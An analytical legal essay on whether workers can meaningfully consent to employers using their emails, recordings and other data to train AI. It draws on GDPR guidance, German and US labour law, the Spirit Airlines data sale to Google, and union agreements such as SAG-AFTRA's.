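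### What the GDPR asks of consent

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to an engineer's emails, recorded calls and keystrokes if someone can link them to her. A firm that owns the copyright in a sales email still needs a legal ground for using the personal data in it. Consent is one of the six grounds in the regulation.

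Article 4(11) of the EU regulation defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. Article 7 requires the firm to prove that it obtained consent, to keep the request clearly separate from anything else in the same document, and to make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Anyone judging whether consent was free must also take "utmost account" of whether a contract depended on consent to data processing that the contract did not need. A European firm that offered severance only to people who agreed to AI training would have trouble showing that their consent was free, because it can pay severance without training a model on their emails.

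The regulation opens with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles. Recital 43 rules out consent in a specific case where there is "a clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation. It mentions public authorities but not employers. The European Commission's first draft in 2012 gave employment as an example, but the lawmakers dropped it. Recital 155 also lets member states set conditions for using employees' data with their consent. An employer can fairly argue that the legislators considered and rejected a ban on workplace consent.

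The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, came close to such a ban in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It reasoned that an employee can rarely refuse her employer "without experiencing the fear or real risk of detrimental effects", and that consent therefore "cannot and should not be" the legal basis for most data processing at work. Its predecessor, WP29, had already concluded that employees can seldom give, refuse or revoke consent freely. The guidelines do not bind judges, but the regulators who wrote them also issue fines.

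The board accepts that workers can consent freely in exceptional cases, when they face no adverse consequences whether or not they agree. In its example, a film crew will be working in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Those who object get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until filming ends, and are not penalised.

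An employer could try to run AI training the same way, asking for volunteers to install a recorder while everyone else carries on as before. But filming ends after a day or two and the firm gains nothing from knowing who moved desks, whereas a company that has told investors its future depends on AI agents may well notice which engineers declined to help build them. The board also counts fear of harm, so an employer with no intention of punishing anyone might still fail the test. It would help if an outside contractor collected the answers and no manager could see them.

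### Specific purposes and permitted incentives

The wording of most training clauses would also be hard to reconcile with Guidelines 05/2020. A firm with several purposes must ask about each one separately, so a worker could agree to an internal search tool and refuse a voice model. If the firm passes data to other companies that want to rely on the same consent, it must name them. A form like xAI's, which allows sub-licensing, could hardly meet these requirements. Consent also lapses if the processing changes considerably.

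Payment is harder to judge. The board allows some incentives, and it distinguishes losing a perk from suffering a detriment. A shopper who withdraws consent and goes back to ordinary discounts has only lost a perk. But if a user withdraws consent and her app stops working properly, that is a detriment, which means her consent was never valid and the company must delete the data. By this reasoning, an employer might offer a small bonus for taking part. But if the bonus were worth a month's rent to a badly paid worker, the employer would have to prove that she could comfortably have gone without it.

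The board also rejects the argument that consent is free because a competitor offers the same service without the data collection. The board was writing about companies and their customers, but the argument resembles employers' usual reply that anyone who dislikes a policy can work somewhere else.

### The Greek decision against PwC

After a complaint, the Greek data protection authority (Hellenic DPA, 2019) investigated PwC's business-services company in Greece, which had required its staff to consent to the processing of their personal data. The regulator wrote that consent in employment "cannot be regarded as freely given", and did not mention the exceptions that the European Data Protection Board allows.

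PwC probably did not need consent for most of its processing of staff data. According to the regulator, it used the data to carry out employment contracts, meet legal duties and run the company efficiently, and the GDPR has other legal grounds for all of these. PwC wrongly told staff that it relied on their consent when it actually relied on another ground, which made them think they could stop the processing by refusing. It had also asked them to sign a statement that the data was relevant to their jobs, which the regulator treated as an attempt to shift the firm's burden of proof onto its employees.

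The regulator fined PwC €150,000, about 0.36 percent of its annual turnover, and gave it three months to comply. If a firm planning a training clause asks staff for consent and some refuse, it cannot use their data on another legal ground. An employer that would train on staff emails regardless of the answer should therefore not ask for consent. The European board also calls it fundamentally unfair to ask for consent while relying on another ground.

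### The German test

Germany has its own test for workplace consent in section 26(2) of its Federal Data Protection Act, available in English in DSGVO-Portal's *FDPA Part 2*. Anyone assessing whether consent was free must consider the employee's dependence on the employer and the circumstances in which she agreed. Consent may be free in particular if it brings her a legal or economic advantage, or if she and the employer "are pursuing the same interests". It normally has to be in writing or electronic form, and the employer must tell her the purpose of the data processing and her right to withdraw consent. The act counts applicants and former employees as employees, so the test also applies to a consent clause in a separation agreement.

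The German legislators' example of an advantage was permission to use company computers privately, according to Baker McKenzie's *Data Processing in the Employment Context*. The employee gains something she wants, and the employer can hardly allow it without handling some of her private data. The Bavarian regulator, BayLDA, adds in *Beschäftigtendatenschutz nach der DS-GVO und dem BDSG-neu* (2017) that the type of data, the depth of the intrusion and the timing also matter. It expects applicants to feel more pressure before they sign a contract than after. An applicant has no salary to lose, but she also has no protection against dismissal and can't tell which refusal will keep her from being hired.

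Whether AI training passes this test could depend on what the model is for. An engineer who lets the firm learn from her code reviews, so that a tool can do the tedious ones, may well share its interest. A call-centre agent whose recordings will train her replacement does not share it, even if she gets a €200 voucher. The "advantage" half of the test is weaker, because almost any payment is an advantage. A judge would have to read it together with the words about dependence, or an employer could satisfy the rule with a small payment.

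Other parts of section 26 are in doubt. In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar rule from the state of Hesse, in a dispute over whether schools needed teachers' consent to livestream their lessons. It held that a national rule on employee data must add real protection for employees and may not just repeat the GDPR. Most German lawyers conclude that section 26(1), which generally permits employers to process the data a job requires, therefore no longer applies. Without it, employers in Germany have to rely on the GDPR itself for permission. The ruling did not depend on the consent test, which does add to the GDPR.

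### What replaces consent

An employer can process data that it needs to perform the employment contract. Guidelines 05/2020 interpret this strictly and give the example of bank details, which a firm needs to pay wages. It is hard to argue that a company must train an agent on an engineer's emails to employ her. The legal bases for meeting legal duties and protecting life don't cover this training either, so most private employers are left with legitimate interests as their legal basis.

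Under Article 6(1)(f), a firm may process data if this is necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate interest, unless the person's interests or fundamental rights override it. Recital 47 of the EU regulation suggests that such an interest could exist where someone is "in the service of" the firm, which includes staff. The firm should also consider what people could reasonably expect when it collected the data. If it wants to reuse an old archive, Article 6(4) also requires it to compare the old purpose with the new one, taking into account the link between them, the setting in which it gathered the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards.

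In December 2024 the board applied the three-step legitimate-interests test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, so a company cannot collect keystrokes just because they may be useful one day. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that the firm could not reach the same goal with less personal data or none. Meta would have had to explain why it could not use paid testers to teach its models about dropdown menus. Zuckerberg in effect gave a reason when he said his staff were cleverer than the people he could hire for the task.

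The last step weighs the firm's interest against the person's. The board held that a privacy notice alone is not enough to show that people reasonably expected the training, which contradicts the American view that notice is enough. Safeguards can tip the balance in the firm's favor, and the board suggests removing identifying details, waiting between announcing the training and starting it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. If the training was unlawful, a regulator can order the firm to erase the data and, in some cases, the model.

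The board's opinion did not cover sensitive data, which may be the bigger obstacle for employers. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, union membership, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but a worker's consent is rarely free, and legitimate interests are not on the list. Staff mailboxes are full of such data, from sick notes to messages to a union representative. A European firm that wants to train an AI agent on staff email must therefore filter out this data very well or find another exception, and it will struggle to find one.

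| | Consent | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The worker | The employer, subject to regulators and courts |
| What the employer must show | That she had a real choice | A real interest, necessity and a fair balance |
| How she can stop it | Withdraw at any time, without a reason | Object because of her particular situation, unless the employer shows compelling grounds |
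| Health or union data | Enough if explicit and free | Not enough alone |

### Two German rulings and the Commission's proposal

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In a preliminary ruling, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Users could object or make their posts private. An employer could cite the case, but the comparison would be weak, because staff emails were never public and the people who wrote them can't easily hide them from the firm.

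In the same month, the Federal Labour Court decided a case closer to the workplace question. An employer had tested the personnel software Workday with real data about its staff. An agreement with its works council allowed some of this, but the company also sent its parent company salaries, home addresses, tax numbers and other details. The court held that the extra data was not necessary for the test, so legitimate interests did not cover it, and awarded the employee who sued €200 for losing control of it. The case did not involve training an AI model, but the same reasoning would apply if it had. An award of €200 is insignificant to a large company, but if 10,000 colleagues could each claim the same, it would owe €2 million.

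In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would confirm that firms may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless EU or national law expressly requires consent. Firms would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and those people would get an unconditional right to object. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. It would give employers a firmer basis for training AI on workers' data and give workers a simpler way to opt out. But workers would have to tell their employer that they object, and they may fear that as much as refusing consent.

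### Wage rights that Americans cannot sign away

American law generally enforces signed agreements, but it makes an exception for the minimum wage and overtime. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets both, and the Supreme Court decided in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945) that a worker could not waive the act's guarantees by private agreement. O'Neil had been a night watchman at the bank, which later paid him the overtime it owed in return for a signed release of his other rights under the act. He sued anyway for the additional damages the act provides, equal to the unpaid wages.

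The Court ruled for O'Neil. It reasoned that Congress had passed the act because employers and workers bargain unequally, and that private waivers would defeat its purpose. It did not need to find that the bank had tricked or threatened him. The justices also thought that a firm should not gain an advantage over its competitors because its staff are more willing to give up their claims.

*Lynn's Food Stores v. United States* (1982) shows why a court might distrust even an undisputed signature. Federal investigators found that the company owed its staff about $10,000 in back pay. Lynn's then offered the employees $1,000 in total to waive their claims, and fourteen signed. Some of them could not speak English, none appeared to have seen a lawyer, and they seemed not to know what the investigators had found. The Eleventh Circuit refused to approve the deal, holding that workers can settle such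 claims only if the Department of Labor supervises the payment or a judge approves the settlement as a fair way to resolve a genuine dispute.

Courts do not all follow *Lynn's*. In *Martin v. Spring Break '83 Productions* (2012), the Fifth Circuit enforced a private settlement because the two sides had a real dispute over how many hours the workers had worked. The Second Circuit has required approval in most cases since *Cheeks v. Freeport Pancake House* (2015). Supervision also costs money, and the legal fees can exceed the amount in dispute when a claim is for a few hundred dollars.

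The wage act hardly applies to AI training today. It would matter if a firm made an hourly worker stay late to record sample tasks, because she could not waive her overtime pay. It is mainly useful here as a model, since it sets a minimum that no private contract can lower and requires an official to check any deal that comes close to it. Lawmakers could, for instance, bar workers from waiving the right to know whether their firm sells recordings of them, and require a state labour agency to approve the standard terms on which firms license employees' voices. A worker could still sell her voice, much as she can sell her labour above the minimum wage.

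### Washington's proposed ban on selling worker data

Mary Fosse's Worker Data Privacy Act, which Washington lawmakers were promoting in early December 2026, would set a minimum of that kind for data. It would be stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because it would ban selling records even without names, while the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. The laws are meant to prevent different things. Removing names may protect a flight attendant's privacy, but an AI model can still learn how to rebook a stranded passenger from her messages with her name removed.

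The sale of Spirit Airlines' data at least partly prompted the bill. The Association of Flight Attendants fought the sale, but Wilkins reports that a federal judge approved it in November, after Google and the union agreed on a privacy covenant meant to anonymise the workers' data. Most workers have no union to negotiate a covenant, so Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council wants a statute that covers everybody.

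The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, gave a further reason in a brief in the Spirit case. EPIC's *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* quotes its warning that if firms can sell worker data, they "will be encouraged to collect as much data as possible" and keep it indefinitely. This is a good argument for banning sales altogether instead of asking each worker, because a worker's consent doesn't remove the firm's incentive to collect more data later.

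The bill's scope is less clear. Wilkins says it aims to stop firms from training their own models and other companies', but the restrictions he reports are on selling and transferring data. If the bill goes no further, Meta could continue its recording programme in Washington unchanged, because the company planned to keep the data and train its own models.

Washington's record on privacy laws does not suggest that Fosse's bill will pass quickly. The state has no general privacy statute, although more than 20 others have copied a bill first written there. GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* reports that one legislator has introduced a version every year since 2021, but the full House has not voted on it because members disagree about whether consumers should be able to sue. Even that bill, Washington State Legislature's *SHB 1671*, would not have helped employees,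 because it excludes anyone "acting in an employment context" from its definition of a consumer. Williams Kastner's *Washington advances bills regulating employer use of AI and electronic monitoring* (2026) reports that a separate bill on monitoring employees failed to leave the House in 2025 and returned in revised form the next year. Fosse's bill may meet the same disagreement over who can sue, and its ban would be much weaker if only a busy attorney general could enforce it.

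### When the employer does the balancing

The usual criticism of the EU position is that it takes a decision away from a worker under pressure and gives it to the employer who was pressuring her. Under the legitimate-interests test, the firm decides whether its own interest outweighs hers. PwC's staff may have gained little from their victory, since the company could go on using much of the same data without asking them. A worker who believed she had some say over her emails might reasonably prefer a flawed choice to having no choice.

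Regulators can reply that the employer's initial decision is open to challenge. The employer must record its reasoning, tell staff which legal ground it relies on and justify itself if a regulator asks. A worker can find out a good deal without a lawyer. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* explains that workers in Ireland can demand to know what data their employer holds and on what legal basis, and that the regulator will ask for the firm's impact assessment if they complain. But according to the same article, most workers are not in a position to be the test case.

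Meta kept its recording programme out of Europe, which is slight evidence that the rules still change what firms do. One company's decision isn't enough to tell whether the cause was the balancing test, the works councils or a wish to avoid a dispute. It does suggest that a large firm with good lawyers did not expect to win easily.

Another response to the criticism is to treat agreement and refusal differently. Pressure at work is a reason to doubt a worker's agreement but not to ignore her refusal, because fear of an employer rarely leads people to refuse it. A law could therefore require the firm to pass the balancing test and also let every worker veto the use of her own data. Her refusal would keep her data out of otherwise lawful training, but her agreement would not make unlawful training lawful. The opt-out that the European board recommends works roughly like this, and lawmakers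 could make it compulsory. It would protect only workers who dared to use it, but the balancing test would still apply to everyone else.

### Workers who would gladly sell

Some workers want to make this bargain. A training presenter a year from retirement might gladly sell her employer an AI version of herself for six months' pay. A law that presumes her consent is invalid costs her that money and treats her as unable to judge her own interests. Economists would add that she may get a lower price, or no offer at all, if firms fear that a regulator will later cancel the deal.

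An American worker can't sell most of what firms want, because her employer already owns her emails and code. A ban on selling those to AI companies would mainly hurt the employer. She does have a real interest in her voice, her face and her general skill, and there is already a market for skill outside her job. RTÉ reports that Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, pays clinicians up to $120 an hour to write diagnostic questions and rank AI answers. A doctor who turns down that work keeps her hospital job. Rules aimed at employers would leave this market alone, and workers are better off selling there because the buyer doesn't control their main income.

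According to RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors, through a partner company, to upload real files from their past and current jobs. A contractor who does this may be selling documents that belong to her employer and describe her colleagues, so her own willingness does not settle whether she should.

In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the Fair Labor Standards Act to workers who did not want to be paid. They worked in a religious foundation's petrol stations, shops and other businesses in return for food, clothing and shelter, and testified that they were volunteers. The Court reasoned that if it made an exception for people who said they had volunteered, employers could use their stronger position to get others to say the same. The foundation's unpaid labour could also push down wages at competing businesses.

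Both points apply to AI training, though not equally. If nine members of a team install the recorder, the tenth becomes conspicuous, so the volunteers make refusal harder for her. An agent trained on their clicks may also do her work, even if she refused. But the Court was enforcing a minimum that Congress had already set, and Congress has set none for training data. The case supports a rule on terms or payment better than it supports a complete ban. The German test is a reasonable compromise for voices and faces, since it allows consent to be valid when the worker gets something worth having. It does little for the colleague who did not sign and may lose her job anyway, which is one reason German law also involves the works council.

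## The view that workers should decide together

People who want workers to decide collectively think this lowers the risk each worker takes by saying no. A manager can single out an engineer who refuses the recorder on her laptop, but not if her union refuses on behalf of 5,000 engineers. They think notices, waiting periods and lawyers leave that risk in place. On their view, a training clause is valid when a union or a works council (a body that employees elect to represent them inside the firm) has agreed to it.

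A group can also afford things that one person cannot. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to find out whether a firm could trace supposedly anonymous messages back to their writers. That is $4 for each of the 5,000 engineers. A union also remains after the signing, so it can check whether the firm kept its promises, while someone who sold her voice and left will probably never know. The union also represents the colleagues whom a volunteer's clicks may help to replace, so it has to consider them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) finds some legal support for negotiating over new workplace technology in the articles on consultation and collective bargaining in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

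### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest dispute of this kind so far began after the employer had closed. Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, cancelled its flights on 2 May 2026. About 17,000 people lost their jobs, according to the proposed class action reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Spirit Airlines Workers Bring Class Suit Over Abrupt Layoffs* (2026). Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that in August Google won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's business data, which it wanted to use to improve its products and AI models. Google bid $10 million. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, had offered $7.5 million, according to Hong (2026) in *‘Adding insult to injury’*.

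The package held roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with spreadsheets and calendars. GW Media Relations' *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) also lists about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records going back to 1986. *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), by two lawyers at EPIC, reports that the list of assets included time cards, payroll records and tax forms. The 97.5 million passenger profiles were not for sale.

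US bankruptcy law helps explain why passengers did better than staff. When a bankrupt company wants to sell its customers' personal information in breach of its own privacy policy, the Bankruptcy Code provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. The code's definition of personal information covers what people provide when buying something for themselves or their household, but not what they provide as employees.

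The Association of Flight Attendants learned of the plan from the bankruptcy papers, according to CWA, its parent union. It objected in court, and the judge postponed the hearing. The union argued, in a passage Hong quotes, that the deal's privacy terms were written for consumers while its "payload is disproportionately employee-facing".

It also had a technical objection. The sale agreement required the contractor removing the names to preserve "referential integrity", the links between records. If the contractor replaces a flight attendant's name with the code 4471 in one email, it has to use 4471 for her in every chat and calendar entry too. Google has good reason to want this, because an AI agent can learn how a team solved a problem only by following the same people from one message to the next. But if one message under 4471 describes a diverted flight, a colleague who remembers that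 flight knows who wrote all the others.

On 8 October, 121 Members of Congress (2026) took up the complaint, writing to the heads of Google and Spirit that workers had less privacy protection than consumers, although Spirit had collected far more private information about its workers. They warned that AI could identify people from data without names. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Representative Steven Horsford and Senator Elizabeth Warren led the letter. It had no legal force. Google replied that it did not want personal information and that an independent third party would remove it before the transfer.

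The union took a less absolute position in court than in public. Its president, Sara Nelson, had said that "our data simply is not for sale" and that the members did not consent. In court, according to Hong, the union said it did not seek to stop the airline from making money from its data. AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* reports that the union wanted the court to exclude all flight attendant data and said it would oppose the sale until that happened.

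### What the unions won

The union did not get that exclusion. On 9 November it withdrew its objection in return for the terms below. Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions withdrew theirs too.

| What the union or the lawmakers wanted | What Google accepted |
|---|---|
| No flight attendant data in the sale | No health or medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety or disciplinary records, or identification documents. Emails and messages stay in after de-identification |
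| A method of de-identification that the affected workers agree to | An independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the unions |
| Enforceable limits on later use | Google must keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to identify anyone |
| A ban on profiling identifiable groups of workers | No such ban among the reported terms |

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Judge Lane found the procedures for de-identifying the data complied with the applicable data protection laws. Those laws place few requirements on a firm that sells employee records, so his finding is weak evidence about the risk.

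Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) calls the result "an historic win for worker privacy protections." The original agreement let Google alone nominate the contractor that would de-identify the data, and Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji complained in October that employees could not enforce any promise Google made about it. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* explains that the union made its withdrawal conditional on a court order that substantially matched the new terms. The union did gain something, because breaking a court order is much riskier for Google than breaking a promise to a defunct airline, though an individual flight attendant might still struggle to enforce the order.

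The terms still have gaps. The contractor can't certify the data until the reviewer has examined its assessment of how easily someone could identify people, but that review may miss what a search of the messages would find. The ban on Google covers identifying people "intentionally or knowingly", as Airways puts it, so a model that happened to repeat a recognisable message would probably not breach it. The November filing also describes a process meant to keep the links between records. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or leaks a dataset like this, somebody finds a way to connect the data points. He sells privacy services, but the lawmakers had made much the same point.

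Nobody asked the individual former employees. Some had other unions, and Bloomberg Government's *Spirit Layoff Suit Puts Spotlight on Labor Rights in Bankruptcy* mentions the machinists' union and the union for nearly 2,000 Spirit pilots. Others, such as the software engineer and the compliance specialist who joined the class action, probably had no union. They seem to have received most of the benefit anyway, because the reviewer has to consider the risk to employees in general, and it would be odd to remove flight attendants' names from an email thread but leave in the engineer's. But the flight attendants' union had accepted later changes to the order only if they preserved its own protections and those of flight attendants, and no one had secured the same condition for the engineer.

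None of the reported terms gives workers any of the money. An equal split of the $10 million among the 17,000 people who lost their jobs would have given each a little under $600. The money goes to Spirit's creditors instead, though Nelson said in August that flight attendants were still waiting for accrued vacation and sick pay.

Collective consent is hard to test at a closed airline. The union could not strike, and its power came mostly from being able to delay a sale that the creditors wanted finished. It deserves credit for safeguards that 17,000 people acting alone would not have won, but it is harder to say that the workers consented, because the union never had a realistic chance to refuse.

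### The American duty to bargain

A union has more power while the firm is still running. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer must bargain with its workers' union over pay, hours and other working conditions, and may not change them on its own while bargaining continues. (Airlines have a similar duty under the Railway Labor Act.) In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board held that the company had to bargain over hidden cameras at work. A program that logs keystrokes and takes screenshots is much like a camera in this respect, so a unionised Meta would probably have had to bargain before installing MCI.

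The duty to bargain does not give workers a veto. If the two sides bargain in good faith and reach an impasse, the employer may put its final offer into effect, and the workers can still strike. Firms can also argue that some decisions belong to management. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company must bargain over the effects on staff of closing part of its business, but not over the closure itself. An employer might make the same argument about training a model on an archive it owns. If the argument succeeded, the union could negotiate over layoffs and staff retraining but not over the model training.

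The duty does, however, affect whether an individual worker's signature is valid. The Supreme Court held in *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944) that an employer cannot use individual contracts to get around collective bargaining. In a 2012 case about the Hotel Bel-Air in Los Angeles, which Epstein Becker Green summarises, the Board found that the hotel had imposed its final offer, including severance payments, before the talks reached an impasse. It ordered the hotel to bargain and to rescind the severance agreements that staff had signed. The agreements failed because the hotel had not finished negotiating with the union, whereas a judge following *Torrez* would have looked at each signer's education and the time allowed.

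One American contract already forbids the kind of collection Meta began. In December 2024, about 25 writers, design analysts and other staff who worked on Google Help for the consultancy Accenture ratified an agreement that bars the firm from monitoring their keystrokes or mouse movements. It also sets up a committee in which managers must consider workers' input on software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Contractors Reach Union Deal Banning Keystroke Monitoring* (2024). The agreement applies to very few workers, and the ban does not cover training a model on the help pages they write.

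### Actors and writers

Hollywood's actors have gone furthest in combining a collective agreement with individual consent. The contract that ended their 2023 strike requires a studio to get a performer's consent before it creates or uses a digital replica of her, and to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the studio uses the replica instead of her on the film that hired her, it must pay her for the days it would otherwise have needed her on set. The union negotiated what a valid consent must include and how much the studio pays for the replica, but each actor still decides whether to consent.

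Unlike an adviser, this can spare the actor from guessing at a price and stop a studio from shopping around for a more desperate actor who will accept a vaguer clause. Some members opposed the deal because a performer who refuses may not get the part. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for video games partly addresses this by letting performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. An individual who withdrew her consent in the middle of a production would risk her career, but a producer cannot single anyone out if all the performers do it on the same day.

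The writers' 2023 contract shows that collective bargaining can stall over AI training. The contract says that AI is not a writer, that studios cannot make writers use it, and that studios must disclose when material they give a writer came from AI. The two sides could not agree about training on scripts, so the guild only reserved its right to argue that such training is unlawful. Studios usually own the scripts, so the guild was asking for rights the law had already given the studios. An office workers' union would face the same problem with emails and code, which their employers usually own.

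### German works councils and the EU Court

In Germany, many employers need the works council's agreement before they can install a recorder. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the Federal Labour Court reads "designed" to include any technology capable of such monitoring. A firm that promises not to evaluate anyone with the data, as Meta did, would therefore still have to negotiate. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can go to court to stop an employer that goes ahead without it. Since 2021, the employer has also had to pay for an outside expert when the council has to assess AI.

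The council's right is limited to monitoring. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. A firm that trains a model on old emails without installing anything new might make a similar argument, but it would have trouble if the system shows who wrote what and when.

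A works agreement between an employer and a works council applies to everyone in the workplace, including those who object, but not to senior executives. Employers had hoped that it could also serve as the legal ground for processing staff data, but the EU's Court of Justice largely ended that hope in December 2024 in *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23), which arose from the Workday dispute. In answer to a question from the Federal Labour Court, it held that such an agreement must satisfy the GDPR's general rules, including those on necessity, legal grounds and sensitive data, as well as its special article on employment. It added that national judges may review the whole agreement, and that the two sides may not compromise on necessity for reasons of cost or convenience.

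So a German works council cannot consent on its members' behalf to something the GDPR forbids. The ruling protects a worker whose representatives traded her data for something else or did not understand what they were approving. An employer might object that it also makes agreements less worth having, since months of negotiation no longer bring certainty. The Federal Labour Court did not have to test the Workday agreement, because the employee stopped contesting the data it covered.

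### The British consultation

British workers have no equivalent of section 87. They can bargain where a firm recognises a union, and in firms with at least 50 staff, 2 percent of the employees can usually ask for formal arrangements under which the firm informs and consults them. The Meta petition would have cleared that threshold in Britain. Consultation means the firm listens to workers before deciding, but it may then do what it had planned.

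TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* describes a 2026 consultation by the Department for Business and Trade, open until 30 September, on whether existing rules are adequate for keystroke logging, biometric surveillance and productivity scoring. The options were guidance without legal force, a formal code of practice and legislation. The announcement also repeated the government's ambition to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, which doesn't suggest it is keen to give workers a veto. A duty to consult would cover a programme like MCI only if ministers defined monitoring by what the software records. If they defined it by purpose, a firm could say it was training a model, not watching its staff.

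### Secrecy in severance offers

Workers can hardly act together if their contracts forbid them to discuss their terms with each other. If a firm lays off forty presenters and offers each a different, confidential sum for the rights to her face, none of them can find out what the others got.

The Labor Board dealt with secrecy of this kind in *McLaren Macomb* in February 2023. A Michigan hospital had permanently furloughed eleven unionised workers and offered them severance if they kept the terms confidential and did not disparage the hospital. The Board held that merely offering such an agreement broke the law, because the terms stopped workers from discussing their conditions or helping colleagues who sought assistance. The rule also covers workplaces without a union, as Epstein Becker Green notes. The decision on Meta's separation agreements reached the same result.

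*McLaren Macomb* still appears to be the Board's law, but it is less secure than it was. The Sixth Circuit upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader change in its precedents. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the memo that had told regional offices to read the decision widely. That did not overrule the decision, which would take a new Board ruling, but the Board often reverses itself after a change of president. Even if the decision stands, it does not cover supervisors, so a firm can lawfully require a departing team leader to keep quiet about what it paid for her voice.

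### Majorities, minorities and people with no vote

Most American workers have no union that could refuse AI training on their behalf. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to one, and the engineers and analysts whose screen recordings most interest AI companies rarely do. In Germany, fewer than half of private-sector employees work somewhere with a works council. If a training clause needed collective agreement to be valid, most American firms would have no worker representatives to ask, so either they could not train on staff data at all or the rule would have to exempt them.

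Supporters answer that the right to decide would give workers a reason to organise, and that a statute could create an elected committee for this single question. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation, so a committee set up by the firm could be illegal. Workers without a union may still act together. The law protects workers who sign a petition like the one at Meta from retaliation, but it does not require the company to negotiate with them.

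Collective consent also binds those who voted against it. About 78 percent of the votes cast on the actors' 2023 contract were in favour, but the contract also covers the members who cast the other 22 percent. The risk is greatest when a deal burdens only some members. A union might accept a voice model trained on 20 call-centre agents in return for a raise for 200 other people. American law gives the 20 agents a claim if the union acts arbitrarily, discriminates or acts in bad faith. The Supreme Court established this duty of fair representation in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), after an all-white union had negotiated Black firemen out of their jobs. A union does not breach the duty merely by making a bargain that is bad for a minority.

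Defenders can say that someone at work always has to live with a decision she dislikes, and that a worker outvoted by her colleagues at least had a vote. That is a reasonable answer for emails and code, which she does not own and which mostly concern the group, but a much weaker one for the use of her face. The actors' contract suggests a sensible division, in which the union sets the terms and the price but each person keeps the right to refuse. The contract also makes refusing safer, because the union can challenge a dismissal that follows.

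Former staff are the hardest group to include in a collective decision. In a 1971 case about the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company, the Supreme Court held that retirees were not employees under the labour act and that the company need not bargain over their existing benefits. A union may choose to speak for people who have left, as the flight attendants' union did after Spirit closed, but former staff can't vote for its leaders, and the union also has current members to look after. Spirit's sale included employee records going back 40 years, many about people who had left long before the airline failed and who may not know that a judge approved the sale.

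Supporters of collective consent could accept this gap and propose that Congress extend the consumer privacy ombudsman's job to employee records, so that someone in every bankruptcy would have to speak for the workers who had left. The ombudsman could not consent for them either, but could recommend which records the judge should leave out.

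## Whether time, advice and money change what workers sign

Supporters of signing rules expect workers to decide more freely with 21 days than with an afternoon, and supporters of the adviser rule expect an hour with a lawyer to have the same effect. European regulators doubt that either does much for someone who depends on the firm. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by checking whether workers who get more time, advice or money sign different things. Only one safeguard, putting a term where people will notice it, has a large field experiment behind it, and it changes what people accept. Waiting periods have almost no evidence behind them, and the evidence on legal advice does not show what is cause and what is effect. Nobody appears to have tested any of these safeguards on a training clause in a real employment contract. Most of the evidence comes from similar decisions,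 such as whether to take a job that comes with an agreement not to compete, or noncompete.

### What people choose when refusing is free

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources to do a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned their answers into a "skill", a set of instructions that others could reuse. Participants corrected the skill, then decided whether to release it to a company repository. For half of them, chosen at random, the skill's users would be human professionals, and for the other half they would be AI systems.

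In the human group, 30 of 31 people agreed (96.8 percent), compared with 23 of 30 in the AI group (76.7 percent). The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but would not have been if one more person in the AI group had agreed. Five people in the AI group worried about being replaced, compared with one in the human group.

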